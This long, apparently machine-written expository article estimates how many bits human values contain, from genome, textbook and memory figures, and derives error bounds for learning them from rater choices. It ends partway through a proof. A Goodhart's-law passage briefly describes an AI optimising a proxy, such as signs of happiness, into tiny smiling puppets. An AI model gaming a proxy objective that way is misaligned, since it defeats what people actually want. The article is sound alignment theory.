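# How many bits human values contain, and how much feedback it takes to specify them

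## What it means to count the bits in human values

AI safety researchers often call human values complex in the technical sense that no short computer program computes them. A program's length can be measured in bits. How many bits would a program need to describe what people care about exactly enough for a machine to rank possible futures? And could people supply that much information, when most of what they tell an AI about their wishes comes as corrections, ratings and choices between two answers?

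### The complexity-of-value thesis

*Complexity of value*, a 2016 entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gave the claim its standard form. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep very capable AI safe. In the entry, he imagines writing an AI that will do the right things "without further looking at humans", so everything it needs in order to prefer the right outcomes has to be inside it when its builders finish. He argues that its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data, and that an AI with a goal short enough to type in would not do acceptable things.

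The thesis is much less plausible without the condition about not looking at humans. Yudkowsky summarizes the thesis as saying that there is no simple and "non-meta" solution. When a reader of Arbital's *Complexity of value* asked what that meant, Yudkowsky gave examples of meta solutions, such as an AI that notices ambiguities in its training examples and asks about them, or one that models human minds and works out what they want. The thesis does not rule these out. "Find out what people want and do it" may well be a short instruction, but it is short because the information stays in the people and the AI has to get it from them.

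Yudkowsky's main evidence that human values contain a lot of information is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake. It includes life, consciousness, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and good reputation, and it ends in "etc.", which the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, calls the tricky part. The items are hard to reduce to one another. For example, an AI designed only to maximize happiness might, if it had little power, give people some freedom because freedom makes them a bit happier. A very powerful one would produce more happiness by creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would no longer have a reason to provide freedom.

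Yudkowsky contrasts this with learning facts. Good reasoning about facts has a compact core, roughly "prefer simpler hypotheses" and "prefer hypotheses that fit the evidence". A mind that acquires this core while looking for fruit trees can later use it to reason about planets and rockets. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may still fail on a fourth.

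Fragility is a separate claim about how much value survives a small error in the description. LessWrong compares it to dialing a telephone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not reach someone who is 90% like your friend. A long description can tolerate errors, as a cookbook tolerates a few misprints, and a short one can fail because of a single error, as a password does. The literature does not always distinguish the two claims. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) uses "fragility of value" for both together.

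Something with a long description can still be learned. Soares points out that nobody can write a rule by hand for recognising a cat in a video, yet a trained system can recognise cats. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) mentions a conjecture that many tasks have no formal specification shorter than a million lines of code. It lists translation and drafting emails among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify, and machines now do both. The length of a description measures how much information has to come from somewhere.

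### Description length

The standard measure for counting the bits in human values is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, is written K and is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and then halts.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a string of 10,000 ones. The program "for i := 1 to 10000; print 1" produces the whole string in 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits a character. A million ones would need only two more characters. For a string of ones and zeros recording 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the obvious program is the word "print" followed by the entire string. That program is slightly longer than 10,000 bits, and almost certainly no other program is much shorter.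 There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, far too few for every longer string to have one, so the chance that a random string has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself is below one in a million.

Most things of interest lie between these extremes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten produces a string that has some pattern but is still quite random, and 10,000 tosses take about 4,700 bits to describe. A string can also look random and still have a short description. The binary digits of π show no visible pattern, but a short program can print any number of them. So looking long and untidy is only weak evidence that something needs a long description, and this applies to Frankena's list too.

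Yudkowsky replies with the counting argument again. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no short description, so any proposal that all of value reduces to one neat principle starts with a very low prior probability. (The entry says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 such strings compress to 990 bytes, but ten bytes are eighty bits, so the fraction is in fact below one in 10²³.) But the counting argument applies to strings drawn at random. Evolution, upbringing and culture produced human values, and whether those processes leave behind mostly pattern or mostly accident is in dispute. The argument does put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a neat principle, and past proposals have a poor record. Jeremy Bentham proposed pleasure, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed that an agent should seek out data it can learn to compress. Soares observes that such an agent could satisfy itself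 by building devices that encrypt dull data and later reveal the key.

Human values are more naturally described as a function than as a string. The function takes in a possible outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is, and its K is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses this quantity for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that using a single number per outcome assumes all of a person's values are commensurable and leaves out the reasons behind the trade-offs.

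### The reference machine, and why nobody can compute K

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on a reference machine, the fixed computer or programming language that runs the programs. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for an object gives a LISP program for the same object, longer only by the size of the compiler. The same method works in the other direction, so for any two general-purpose languages, the two values of K differ by at most a constant, however large the object. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) restates this result, the invariance theorem, in current notation.

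Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a statement such as "K of this object is 500" means little by itself, because K depends on the choice of language up to a constant that could be much larger than 500. A compiler of a few million bits hardly matters if human values take billions of bits, but if they take only a few thousand, the choice of language may determine the answer. One could even design a machine that computes human values with a single instruction. K would be tiny on that machine, but only because all the information would be in the machine itself. To count the bits honestly, one has to choose a plain reference machine beforehand and state anything else the count relies on.

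A worse difficulty is that no program can take in an arbitrary object and return its K. The proof resembles the paradox of "the smallest number not nameable in under twenty words", a phrase that itself names the number in under twenty words. Suppose a program for K existed. We could use it to write another program, say of 1,000 bits, that searches through all strings in order and prints the first whose description length is at least m. If m is one million, the search program and m together take about 1,040 bits. A program of about 1,040 bits would then print a string that supposedly has no program shorter than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the program for K cannot exist.

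Upper bounds on K are easier to find, because any program that prints the object shows that K is no greater than that program's length. An ordinary file compressor such as gzip will supply one. More searching can lower the bound, but there is no general way to tell when to stop, since a much shorter program may remain undiscovered. Grünwald and Vitányi also show that a sound system of mathematical axioms can prove only finitely many strings to be random. In practice, a short program that worked would refute the complexity-of-value thesis at once, while the thesis's defenders can only accumulate plausibility arguments and failed attempts to find such a program.

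Even upper bounds are harder to establish for functions than for strings. Anyone with a candidate program for a string can run it and compare the output with the string. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) notes that for a function with infinitely many inputs, this comparison would never end. A proposed program for human values has the same problem, because people could approve its verdicts on a million outcomes and it might still go wrong on the next.

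### The universal prior

Description length also gives a way to assign probabilities before seeing any evidence. The universal prior gives a hypothesis of length K a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most one, as probabilities must, provided that no valid program is the beginning of another valid program. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

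Grünwald and Vitányi call this a rigorous form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The universal prior is attractive because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and that weight is never smaller than the one a rival computable prior gives by more than a fixed factor, roughly 2 to the power of the rival's own description length. The drawback is that the weights shrink quickly as hypotheses get longer. A hypothesis that is 100 bits longer than another starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. Because K is uncomputable, no real learner can use the universal prior exactly, but it serves as an ideal for judging real learners.

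### Three variants of description length

Plain K assumes that the reader of the description has no prior knowledge and unlimited time, and that the match must be perfect. None of these assumptions holds for an AI that people might build, and relaxing each one gives a variant of the measure.

Conditional description length, K(x given y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it is given y. If y is a dictionary, the program can specify a word by its page and line. A small K(x given y) can be mistaken for evidence that x is simple on its own. In the discussion of *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, a LessWrong post, one participant pointed to findings that a single direction in a language model's internal activity can separate good conduct from bad, and took this as a sign that values are simple. Another replied that the direction relies on everything the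 model already knows about goodness. The model probably has a direction for "elephant" too, but sending an alien one 16-bit number would not explain elephants to it. The direction is a short description of good conduct only when the model is given, and it describes nothing without the model.

Limits on computing power, by contrast, raise the number of bits needed. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end fits on a page, but no computer could finish running it. For human values, the shortest program might be far shorter than any that could be run. Yudkowsky allows that a Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with perhaps 100 states might pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories until a species like ours turned up. With two symbols on its tape, such a machine has a table of 200 entries at under nine bits each, or about 1,700 bits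 in all. But running it would take an absurd amount of computation, and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. Yudkowsky therefore restricts the thesis to methods that are feasible and morally acceptable. This is a large concession, because it leaves open that human values have a short program in the purely mathematical sense.

The last variant measures the shortest program that gives a close enough match instead of a perfect one. If one digit in ten may be wrong, the earlier example of 10,000 fair coin tosses takes about 5,300 bits instead of 10,000. How much this shortens the program for human values depends on how much error is tolerable, and so on how fragile those values are.

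The LessWrong essay *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* contains a rough case that shows all of these effects.

- With unlimited computing power and nothing free, its author starts from the genomes of humans and of enough crops to feed them, along with some biochemistry and facts about the Earth. A vast computer could simulate whole societies from these and study what the simulated people value. The data come to around 10 billion bytes.
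- If the reader is an AI only slightly more capable than a person, it needs the results spelled out. The author allows a hundred thick textbooks on each of a hundred subjects, which makes 100 billion to a trillion bytes.
- If the AI need only look after people about as well as a zoo looks after its animals, some twenty such books might do, or about 100 million bytes. Here the author also lets the AI question a language model about how people would react, and counts the model as free.

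The zookeeper figure reflects both a lower standard and free material. To see the effect of free material alone, suppose the AI already has the ten thousand textbooks. The description then only has to list their titles, which at a hundred characters each takes a million bytes, a hundred-thousandth of the library or less. The AI would also need a program to connect the books to the world, and nobody knows how long that program is. These figures are guesses to the nearest power of ten at best, but the estimate has fallen from a trillion bytes to a million with no change in human values.

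### What "human values" might name

The meaning of "human values" is no more settled than the way to measure their bits. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, remark that the expression is flexible and that authors often leave its meaning at an intuitive level. It can refer to at least four things, each with its own description length.

"Human values" can mean the preferences of one person, including their taste in jam and every other preference their experiences have given them. Much of this detail doesn't matter morally, but a full description has to include it.

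"Human values" can mean a core that nearly everyone shares. The core might take considerably fewer bits to describe than any one person's preferences, since it omits what is particular to each person. Once the core is specified, specifying one person's preferences takes only the bits that describe how that person differs from it.

Some philosophers use "human values" to mean the ideal values people would hold after learning more and thinking longer. If a definite procedure turns a person's present values into the ideal ones, then describing the person and the procedure is enough to specify the ideal. The ideal therefore contains no more bits than those two descriptions together, counting any facts and arguments that the procedure uses. It might contain far fewer, if reflection discards most of the detail. LessWrong's wiki grants that the morally relevant values could form a tractable subset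 of the whole.

The last and most modest thing to measure is a rule good enough to keep an AI from doing serious harm. People disagree about whether such a rule can be short. A reader of Arbital's entry argued that the exact degree of complexity hardly matters for policy, because people are obviously not ready to commit permanently to any written goal, even if all they wanted were diamonds. Yudkowsky answered that it matters a great deal for modest tasks. If humanity's long-term destiny were the only thing that was hard to describe, an AI that carried out limited requests would be safe enough. But if "paint all the cars pink" also needs a long description to stop the AI from filling galaxies with pink cars, then the safe rule is long too.

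### Why the number matters

Anyone who cannot write down human values in full will give an AI a proxy objective instead. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to diverge from the real goal once somebody optimises it hard. Bill Hibbard once proposed an AI that would act to produce the signs of human happiness, such as smiles and cheerful voices. Soares replies that the easiest way to produce them is to build huge numbers of tiny smiling puppets. The proxy leaves out size and moral worth, and an optimiser will push whatever its objective leaves out to any extreme that raises the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) builds a formal model on the same premise, that people care about more attributes of the world than they can list for a machine. One proposed remedy is to have the AI spread its belief over a very broad range of objectives, so that the true one is at least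 among the candidates. Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that this is enough, because a mixture of nearly right objectives may be just one more nearly right objective, and an optimiser can sacrifice a candidate of low weight to score better on the others. The universal prior is as broad as a computable range of candidates can be, and it gives the true values a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. Evidence has to make up for that small weight before the true values can dominate the AI's decisions, and a yes-or-no answer from a person carries at most one bit.

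## Estimating how long a description of human values would be

People have estimated K for human values by starting from something whose size is easier to find, such as a genome or a shelf of textbooks, and arguing that a reader with enough computing power could work out the values from it. If the argument holds, the estimate is an upper bound. None of these estimates gives a lower bound, because nobody can rule out a shorter program.

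### The size of the genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to specify, so one copy of the genome comes to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People carry two copies, which Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025) estimates at about 12 billion bits, or 1.5 gigabytes.

The bits in this sum measure storage space, so the total would be the same if every letter in the sequence were an A. Description length depends on how far the sequence can be compressed. Using no outside data, the best compression programs shorten a single copy by about 25%, to about 4.65 billion bits (580 megabytes). Dynomight guesses that the second copy adds almost no bits, since it is nearly identical to the first. The compressed size plus the size of the unpacking program is an upper bound on K for the DNA.

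Other programs compress a genome by more than 99%, to under 120 million bits, by storing a reference genome once and recording only where a given person's genome differs from it. These differences are few because any two people's DNA is about 99.6% identical. The compressed size measures information in Claude Shannon's sense, as the number of bits needed to pick one item from a pool that sender and receiver both know. Dynomight compares this to a friend who only ever sends the same three photographs of rabbits. Each photograph takes a megabyte to store, but a bit or two is enough to identify which one was sent. This is the wrong measure for human values because it leaves out the reference genome, which holds nearly everything that makes people want food or company. It might suit a smaller task, such as describing how one person's inborn temperament differs from everyone else's.

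Much of the genome may also do nothing. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, notes that most human DNA seems to be junk, in the sense that natural selection does not preserve it for any function. Only about 1% codes for proteins, but that share is too small to use as the answer, since most of the sequence that selection has conserved lies outside it. Dynomight proposes asking how short the DNA could get and still grow into a person with the same looks, behaviour and abilities, and guesses that between 2% and 25% would have to stay. Of 12 billion bits, that is 240 million to 3 billion, or 30 to 375 megabytes. (The essay prints double these figures because its last sum counts the two bits per letter twice.)

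*Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) gives an even smaller estimate. Smith follows information from DNA through RNA and proteins to the brain, counts the bits at each stage, and takes the smallest count as the best estimate, since whatever the DNA contributes has to pass through that stage. Non-junk DNA contains about 100 million bits. The smallest count is for the proteome, the network of interacting proteins and other chemicals in a cell, which contains 2.4 million or 32 million bits depending on whether the splicing of gene transcripts counts as part of it. Smith then assumes that 2% of this information accounts for humans being intelligent when other animals are not, which leaves 6 or 81 kilobytes.

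That last step would be a mistake for a description of human values, which has to include hunger, pain and attachment to one's young even though mice and other mammals have them too. The figures to use from Smith are therefore those for the whole proteome, 0.3 or 4 megabytes, each of which Smith trusts to within a factor of three.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, reaches a similar size from a limit on how fast selection can add design information to a species. If each pair has N offspring and the population stays level, two of the N survive to breed, so selection chooses one in N/2. Worden argues that this adds at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, or one bit when N is four. The limit counts only information that shows in bodies or behaviour. For example, a species that goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue has gained one bit. Animals with brains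 have had perhaps 100 million generations. Worden supposes, for illustration, that a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, which would cap the design of any animal brain at about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The human brain expanded so recently that only a few percent of its design could be unique to humans.

The physicist David MacKay had reached a much higher limit. In his model, a species that reproduces sexually can gain around √G bits per generation, where G is the size of its genome in bits. With Worden's figure of 10⁸ for the human genome, that is 10,000 bits per generation, or a trillion bits over 100 million generations. The genome can hold far less than that, so the speed of selection would not limit how much information it contains. MacKay's model assumes that each good letter of DNA adds a small amount to fitness regardless of the other letters. Worden objects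 that the effects of enzymes in a chain of reactions are more like multiplication, since one broken enzyme can make the rest useless.

The objection is a good one, but it does not establish Worden's own number, so ten million bits is best read as an informed guess. Worden concedes that his proof is not rigorous, and his formula counts only offspring, while selection also acts on sperm and eggs. Hledík derives a more general bound that depends on population size and on how much fitness varies, and gives a case where random drift breaks Worden's limit.

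### Does the genome bound human values?

All of these figures describe DNA or what DNA builds. To get from there to values, a program would need more parts:

K(values) ≤ K(genome) + K(cell and chemistry) + K(environment) + K(reading rule) + a small constant

The reading rule turns a simulated person or society into a judgment about outcomes. The inequality holds because a program containing all four parts would compute human values. Anyone who quotes the genome's size as a bound on human values assumes that the other three terms are small.

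The cell and its chemistry probably add little to the length of the description. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, and *A framework for parsing heritable information* (2019) treats the arrangement of molecules in an organism's first cell as a second store of inheritance beside the sequence. But the genome encodes most of the machinery that reads it, and the laws of physics that govern the rest can be described briefly.

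The argument has trouble accounting for the environment. In the discussion of *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, one participant objected that the length of a reward function is a poor bound on the values it trains, because the mind also learns from its experience, which takes a very long description. Similarly, the code that trains a large model is much smaller than the finished model. Smith estimates that a person takes in 4 × 10¹⁵ bits of visual information over a lifetime, more than 600,000 times the size of the genome. All of this arrives after the proteome stage, so the small amount of information that can pass through that stage does not limit it.

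Defenders of the genome bound reply that growth from a seed creates no design information. The video game Minecraft can generate an enormous landscape from one short number, called a seed. But if a player wants a particular arrangement at a particular spot, and describing it takes 100 bits, they would have to search roughly 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find it, and the seed they found would itself be about 100 bits long. The same applies to inborn drives. A malnourished body spends less energy on keeping warm because one specific group of brain cells connects to another, and some stretch of DNA has to account for that connection forming instead of one of the many useless ones.

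This reply works for inborn features but not for learned ones, because a learning algorithm takes in useful information that was absent from its code. The matter then depends on how much of human value is learned, and *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that most of it is. The genome has no easy way to refer to concepts that a brain will form only years later, so it more plausibly fixes simple things: the brain's learning architecture, its broad reward systems and their settings. If that is right, the inborn part is short, but it is a worse guide to the length of the whole description. The LessWrong essay that took zookeeping as its modest standard of care excludes history and social context from its own genome bound.

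The bound would hold if the program had unlimited computing power, because it could recompute the environment instead of storing it. The participant who raised the objection grants that a few bits would then be enough, since simple physical laws produced both the brain's reward function and everything the brain learned from. The program would still need some bits to specify which history to look at. If any species much like ours will do, it needs few, since picking one out of a hundred billion candidates takes 37 bits. If it has to be the actual human past, with the religions and music that people ended up with, every chance event that mattered adds more bits, and nobody has an estimate of the total.

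The remaining part is the reading rule, which in the zookeeper essay is the program that studies the simulated societies. We can't estimate the length of this program from the genome's size.

### Counting textbooks

No real machine will grow societies from DNA, so the zookeeper essay instead estimates the description's length in books, from twenty manuals (10⁸ bytes) to ten thousand well-illustrated textbooks (10¹² bytes). A few good parenting books, about 10⁷ bytes, can make a noticeable difference to how parents do, so the essay estimates that everything parents have learned about raising children would take around ten times that, or 10⁸ bytes.

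The range of 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, which the author remarks would fit on a USB stick, is a guess at both ends. It estimates how much an AI needs at the start to treat people tolerably while it keeps learning about them, which is not quite K for human values. The author suspects that a finished model of human values, in any usable format, would be "truly vast". Unlike the AI in Arbital's thesis, the zookeeper's AI can keep listening to people's complaints.

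The books also contain a great deal that is not about values. A medical textbook explains how a drug affects the liver, but rarely why anyone should care about the patient or how much pain an extra month of life is worth. An AI needs medical knowledge to act well, but it could learn this from the same sources as the rest of its science, so a count of value information should leave it out. Including such material makes the high figure much too high.

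Even the low figure is also too low, because books assume a reader who already understands people. Parenting manuals are the clearest example, since their readers have human brains, had parents of their own, and can usually tell when a child is frightened. The manuals add to what these readers already have, and we can infer very little about the size of that from ten megabytes of advice. The essay fills the gap with a language model whose length it doesn't count, so it estimates K(adequate care given a language model).

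The essay defends the method with a thought experiment. Human explorers find a planet whose intelligent inhabitants have wiped themselves out, leaving behind their biology, their libraries and their internet. The explorers decide to raise a new generation of the aliens, using lifelike puppets as parents. The essay puts the chance of a horrible failure at the first attempt below 10%, and the chance that the explorers would soon do better than abusive alien parents above 50%. The story is fairly persuasive about how much an outsider can learn from a library they can read. But it assumes the explorers have a working translation of the alien languages, and building the equivalent for a machine that starts with nothing may be most of the work. The essay also takes up the separate question of whether a description that is 99.9% right would be good enough.

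### What people measurably know

Psychologists' attempts to measure how much information people remember give some check on these guesses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the best-known attempt, by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. Landauer reanalysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or heard words and music, and later took sensitive tests such as true-or-false questions. He estimated how much they had retained by comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then divided by study time and got close to two bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

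Estimates based on the brain's hardware are far higher. A few bits for each of the brain's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses would total at least 10¹³ bits, though nobody knows how much of that capacity is redundant. Hunter (1988) challenged Landauer's figure in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, and Landauer (1988) replied by drawing the distinction in his title, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Smith thinks 10¹⁰ to 10¹³ bits is closer to the truth.

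If Landauer is roughly right, the objection from experience is weaker. A person takes in 4 × 10¹⁵ bits through the eyes but keeps only about 10⁹, which is less than the genome holds. Together, a person's inborn and remembered information comes to about 7.2 billion bits, or 900 megabytes. This is still a guess, because the experiments measured memory for words and pictures, and a childhood can change what someone fears or finds disgusting in ways that wouldn't show up on a true-or-false test. These are also Shannon bits, and the figure of 10 to 14 bits for remembering one picture assumes a brain that can already see.

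A cruder method, copying the whole adult brain, avoids the doubt about what memory tests miss. At one bit or more for each of the 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that Smith counts, the copy would take at least 25 terabytes. A program that could run the copy and question it would give that person's verdicts. The description needs nothing more to cover cases the person has never considered, because their verdicts on those cases would come from the brain together with whatever facts and arguments they meet.

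Estimating from behaviour gives a smaller total. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister of tasks from typing to memory contests, which found that people's actions typically determine the outcome at a rate of about 10 bits a second. At that rate, sixteen waking hours a day for seventy years produces about 15 billion bits, so a list of everything a person chose to do would fit in under two gigabytes. The list would not contain the person's values, because it would leave out what they would have chosen in situations they never faced.

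The most careful count covers only language. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an English speaker has to learn 12.5 million bits of information about the language. Grammar takes about 700 bits, the forms of 40,000 words and idioms take 400,000, and knowing roughly how common each one is takes 80,000. Nearly all the rest is for word meanings. Mollica and Piantadosi treated meanings as regions in a space of about 300 dimensions and used a database of word relations to compare the distance between near neighbours with the width of the whole space. This gave about one bit per dimension, so specifying the meaning of a word like "accordion" takes about 300 bits, and 40,000 words take 12 million.

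The estimates range from 0.8 million to 40.8 million bits. At the low end, children are assumed to be born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words, which takes 554,000 bits. The total falls more than fifteenfold when the concepts are innate, and any estimate for values will be just as sensitive to how much the reader already understands.

*Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* makes a looser estimate of a person's general knowledge by comparing it with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It assumes that the everyday things an average person knows that are not in the encyclopaedia roughly balance the things in the encyclopaedia that the person does not know. The compressed *Britannica* fits on two CDs, or about a billion bytes, so a person's general knowledge would be about the same size. That is several times Landauer's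 figure but far below the ten thousand textbooks.

### The case for a much shorter description

Several arguments suggest that human values need only a small part of all this. One is that the genome is short and has to build an entire body, which leaves little room for inborn value machinery, perhaps enough for tens or hundreds of parts as complicated as a crude face detector. The steering circuits, the largely innate parts of the brain that produce drives and rewards, might therefore have a short description. This is compatible with the complexity of value, because a simple generator can produce complicated values when it runs on a complicated world. But an AI builder who wanted to use the generator would also have to supply that world, or something close to it.

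*value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* goes further, arguing that evolution squeezed motivation through a few narrow channels, so perhaps ten dimensions drive most behaviour. Its author is confident of the direction but not of the numbers. On this view, people's values are inconsistent because they were heavily compressed. A small number of dimensions could still take many bits to describe, because even a single dimension such as "How fair is this?" might need a long program to compute. The participant who objected to the genome bound doubts that the bottleneck is needed, since any effective learner already favours simple solutions. They also think that human values are complicated but do not use up all the brain's spare capacity.

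A description of human values may also be shorter because, according to *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, evolved moral intuitions rank outcomes only in part. They apply clearly to killing everyone and to fairness, but hardly at all to the geography of Jupiter's moons. Many utility functions fit the clear cases, and whoever writes the description can choose the shortest. This shortens the description without leaving out anything people value, provided they are indifferent wherever their intuitions don't apply. But people may just not have faced those questions yet, and a powerful AI would act in exactly those unfamiliar situations.

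For a low estimate, suppose human values consist of fifty basic goods, a strength for each, and an adjustment for each of the 1,225 pairs for how one good affects the worth of another. At Mollica and Piantadosi's 300 bits per concept and 10 bits per number, the total is about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. Most philosophers would think this model of value far too crude. Even if it were adequate, the 300 bits for "friendship" identify it only for a reader who already has the space of human meanings and can recognise friendship in the world.

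A program that includes those meanings would be much larger, and some language models are existing examples. Another participant in the bottleneck discussion pointed out that some models with a grasp of goodness have about eight billion parameters, which take up eight gigabytes at one byte each. An ordinary computer can run such a model, and whatever the model computes has a K of at most about 64 billion bits plus the length of the short program that runs it. This is an upper bound only for the model's approximation to human values. The description is far shorter if an AI already has the model.

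In the table, a megabyte is a million bytes. The rows for language and memory are there for scale.

| Method | What it describes | Size | Computing power assumed | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, one copy | DNA sequence | 6.2 billion bits (775 MB) | Enough to simulate development and whole societies | Upper bound for the inborn part only |
| Genome, compressed | DNA sequence | 4.65 billion bits (580 MB) | The same | Upper bound for the inborn part only |
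| Useful share of DNA (Dynomight) | DNA needed to grow the same person | 240 million to 3 billion bits (30 to 375 MB) | The same | Guess |
| Proteome (Smith) | A cell's network of interacting chemicals | 2.4 or 32 million bits (0.3 or 4 MB) | The same | Guess, to within a factor of three |
| Speed of selection (Worden) | Inborn design of an animal brain | Up to 10 million bits (1.25 MB) | The same | Disputed upper bound |
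| Re-running evolution | Values of some species like ours | About 1,700 bits | Unlimited | Guess |
| Genome plus memory | One person's inborn and remembered information | 7.2 billion bits (900 MB) | Enough to simulate a person | Guess |
| Copy of an adult brain | One person's values | 200 trillion bits or more (25 TB) | Enough to run the brain | Rough upper bound, if a bit or so per synapse is enough |
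| Twenty manuals | Care at a zookeeper's standard | 800 million bits (100 MB) | An AI of about human ability with a language model | Guess |
| Ten thousand textbooks | Knowledge for looking after people well | 800 billion to 8 trillion bits (100 GB to 1 TB) | An AI of about human ability | Guess |
| Language model | The model's own approximation to goodness | 64 billion bits (8 GB) | An ordinary computer | Upper bound for the approximation |
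| Fifty weighted goods | A crude theory of value | 28,000 bits (3.5 KB) | Modest, for a reader that has the concepts | Guess |
| English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | What a speaker learns about the language | 12.5 million bits (1.5 MB) | A human learner | Estimate, for scale |
| Lifetime memory (Landauer) | What one person remembers | About 1 billion bits (125 MB) | A human brain | Estimate, for scale |

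## Turning a description length into a bound on errors

Estimates of K for human values range from a few thousand bits to several trillion. To see what such a number implies, suppose a rater picks the better output in each of many pairs, and an AI guesses each answer before hearing it. If the AI starts from the universal prior and a program of K bits computes the rater's answers, the AI will guess wrong at most K times, however many pairs it sees. When the rater's answers are partly random, the limit is higher but still proportional to K.

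### A rater who never errs

Suppose a rater always picks the output their values favour. The learner starts with every program that reads a pair of outputs and returns a choice, and it gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. For each pair, it takes a weighted majority vote, adding up the weight of the programs that choose each output and predicting the output with more. After it receives the rater's choice, it discards every program that chose the other output.

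The weights initially add up to at most one. Whenever the vote is wrong, the programs that voted for the wrong option held at least half of the remaining weight, and the learner discards them all. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2⁻ᵐ. It still includes the 2⁻ᴷ held by the program that computes the rater's choices, because that program never gets a pair wrong. So 2⁻ᴷ is at most 2⁻ᵐ, which means the learner makes at most K mistakes.

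In a small example, the rater now approves or rejects single answers, and the learner knows only that the rater insists on some combination of truth, kindness and brevity. The eight possible combinations, including the empty one, are the learner's hypotheses, and each starts with a weight of 1/8, or 2⁻³. The rater actually insists on truth and brevity.

| Answer shown | Vote of the remaining hypotheses | Learner's guess | Rater's verdict | Hypotheses left |
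|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and short, but unkind | 4 approve, 4 reject | Reject | Approve | 4 |
| Kind and short, but false | 2 approve, 2 reject | Approve | Reject | 2 |
| True and kind, but long | 1 approves, 1 rejects | Approve | Reject | 1 |

This is the worst case for the learner, because every vote is a tie that it breaks the wrong way. After three mistakes, only the right hypothesis remains. If the first answer had been false, unkind and long, seven of the eight hypotheses would have rejected it. The learner would have guessed right but discarded only one hypothesis.

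Marcus Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves the same limit by adding up surprise. A learner that guesses wrong must have given the actual answer a probability of one half or less, so the answer carried at least one bit of surprise. The learner gives the whole true sequence of answers a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ, so the total surprise is at most K bits and the learner can make at most K wrong guesses.

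No method improves on this bound in the worst case. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers to n yes-or-no questions, and whatever a learner guesses, one of those sequences contradicts every guess. The argument doesn't depend on which questions are asked or in what order.

The choice of weights affects the limit, since a hypothesis that starts with weight w allows up to log₂(1/w) mistakes. Raising the weight of one hypothesis lowers the limit for raters who fit it and raises the limit for others. Hutter shows that weights of 2⁻ᴷ are a safe compromise, because any other scheme with a short program can improve the bounds by at most a constant.

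### Raters whose answers are partly random

People contradict themselves, and a single mistake by the rater would make this learner permanently discard the right program. Solomonoff, who proposed universal prediction in 1964, proved a bound in 1978 that allows for randomness. In this version, each hypothesis gives probabilities instead of definite answers. After each answer, the learner multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the answer, then rescales the weights.

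For each pair, let p be the true probability that the rater picks the first output, and let q be the learner's estimate of it. K is now the length of the shortest program that computes p, so it covers the rater's slips as well as their values. Solomonoff's bound is:

expected total of (q − p)² over all pairs ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K ≈ 0.35 K

The proof, which Hutter sets out in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, has five steps.

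1. The learner's probability for a whole sequence of answers is a weighted sum over all the hypotheses. The true hypothesis alone contributes 2⁻ᴷ times the true probability. The true probability of any sequence is therefore at most 2ᴷ times the learner's.
2. Take the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is at most K ln 2. Its average under the true probabilities is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. So the relative entropy is also at most K ln 2, however long the sequence.
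3. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its answers, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per pair. The average value of each term is d = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).
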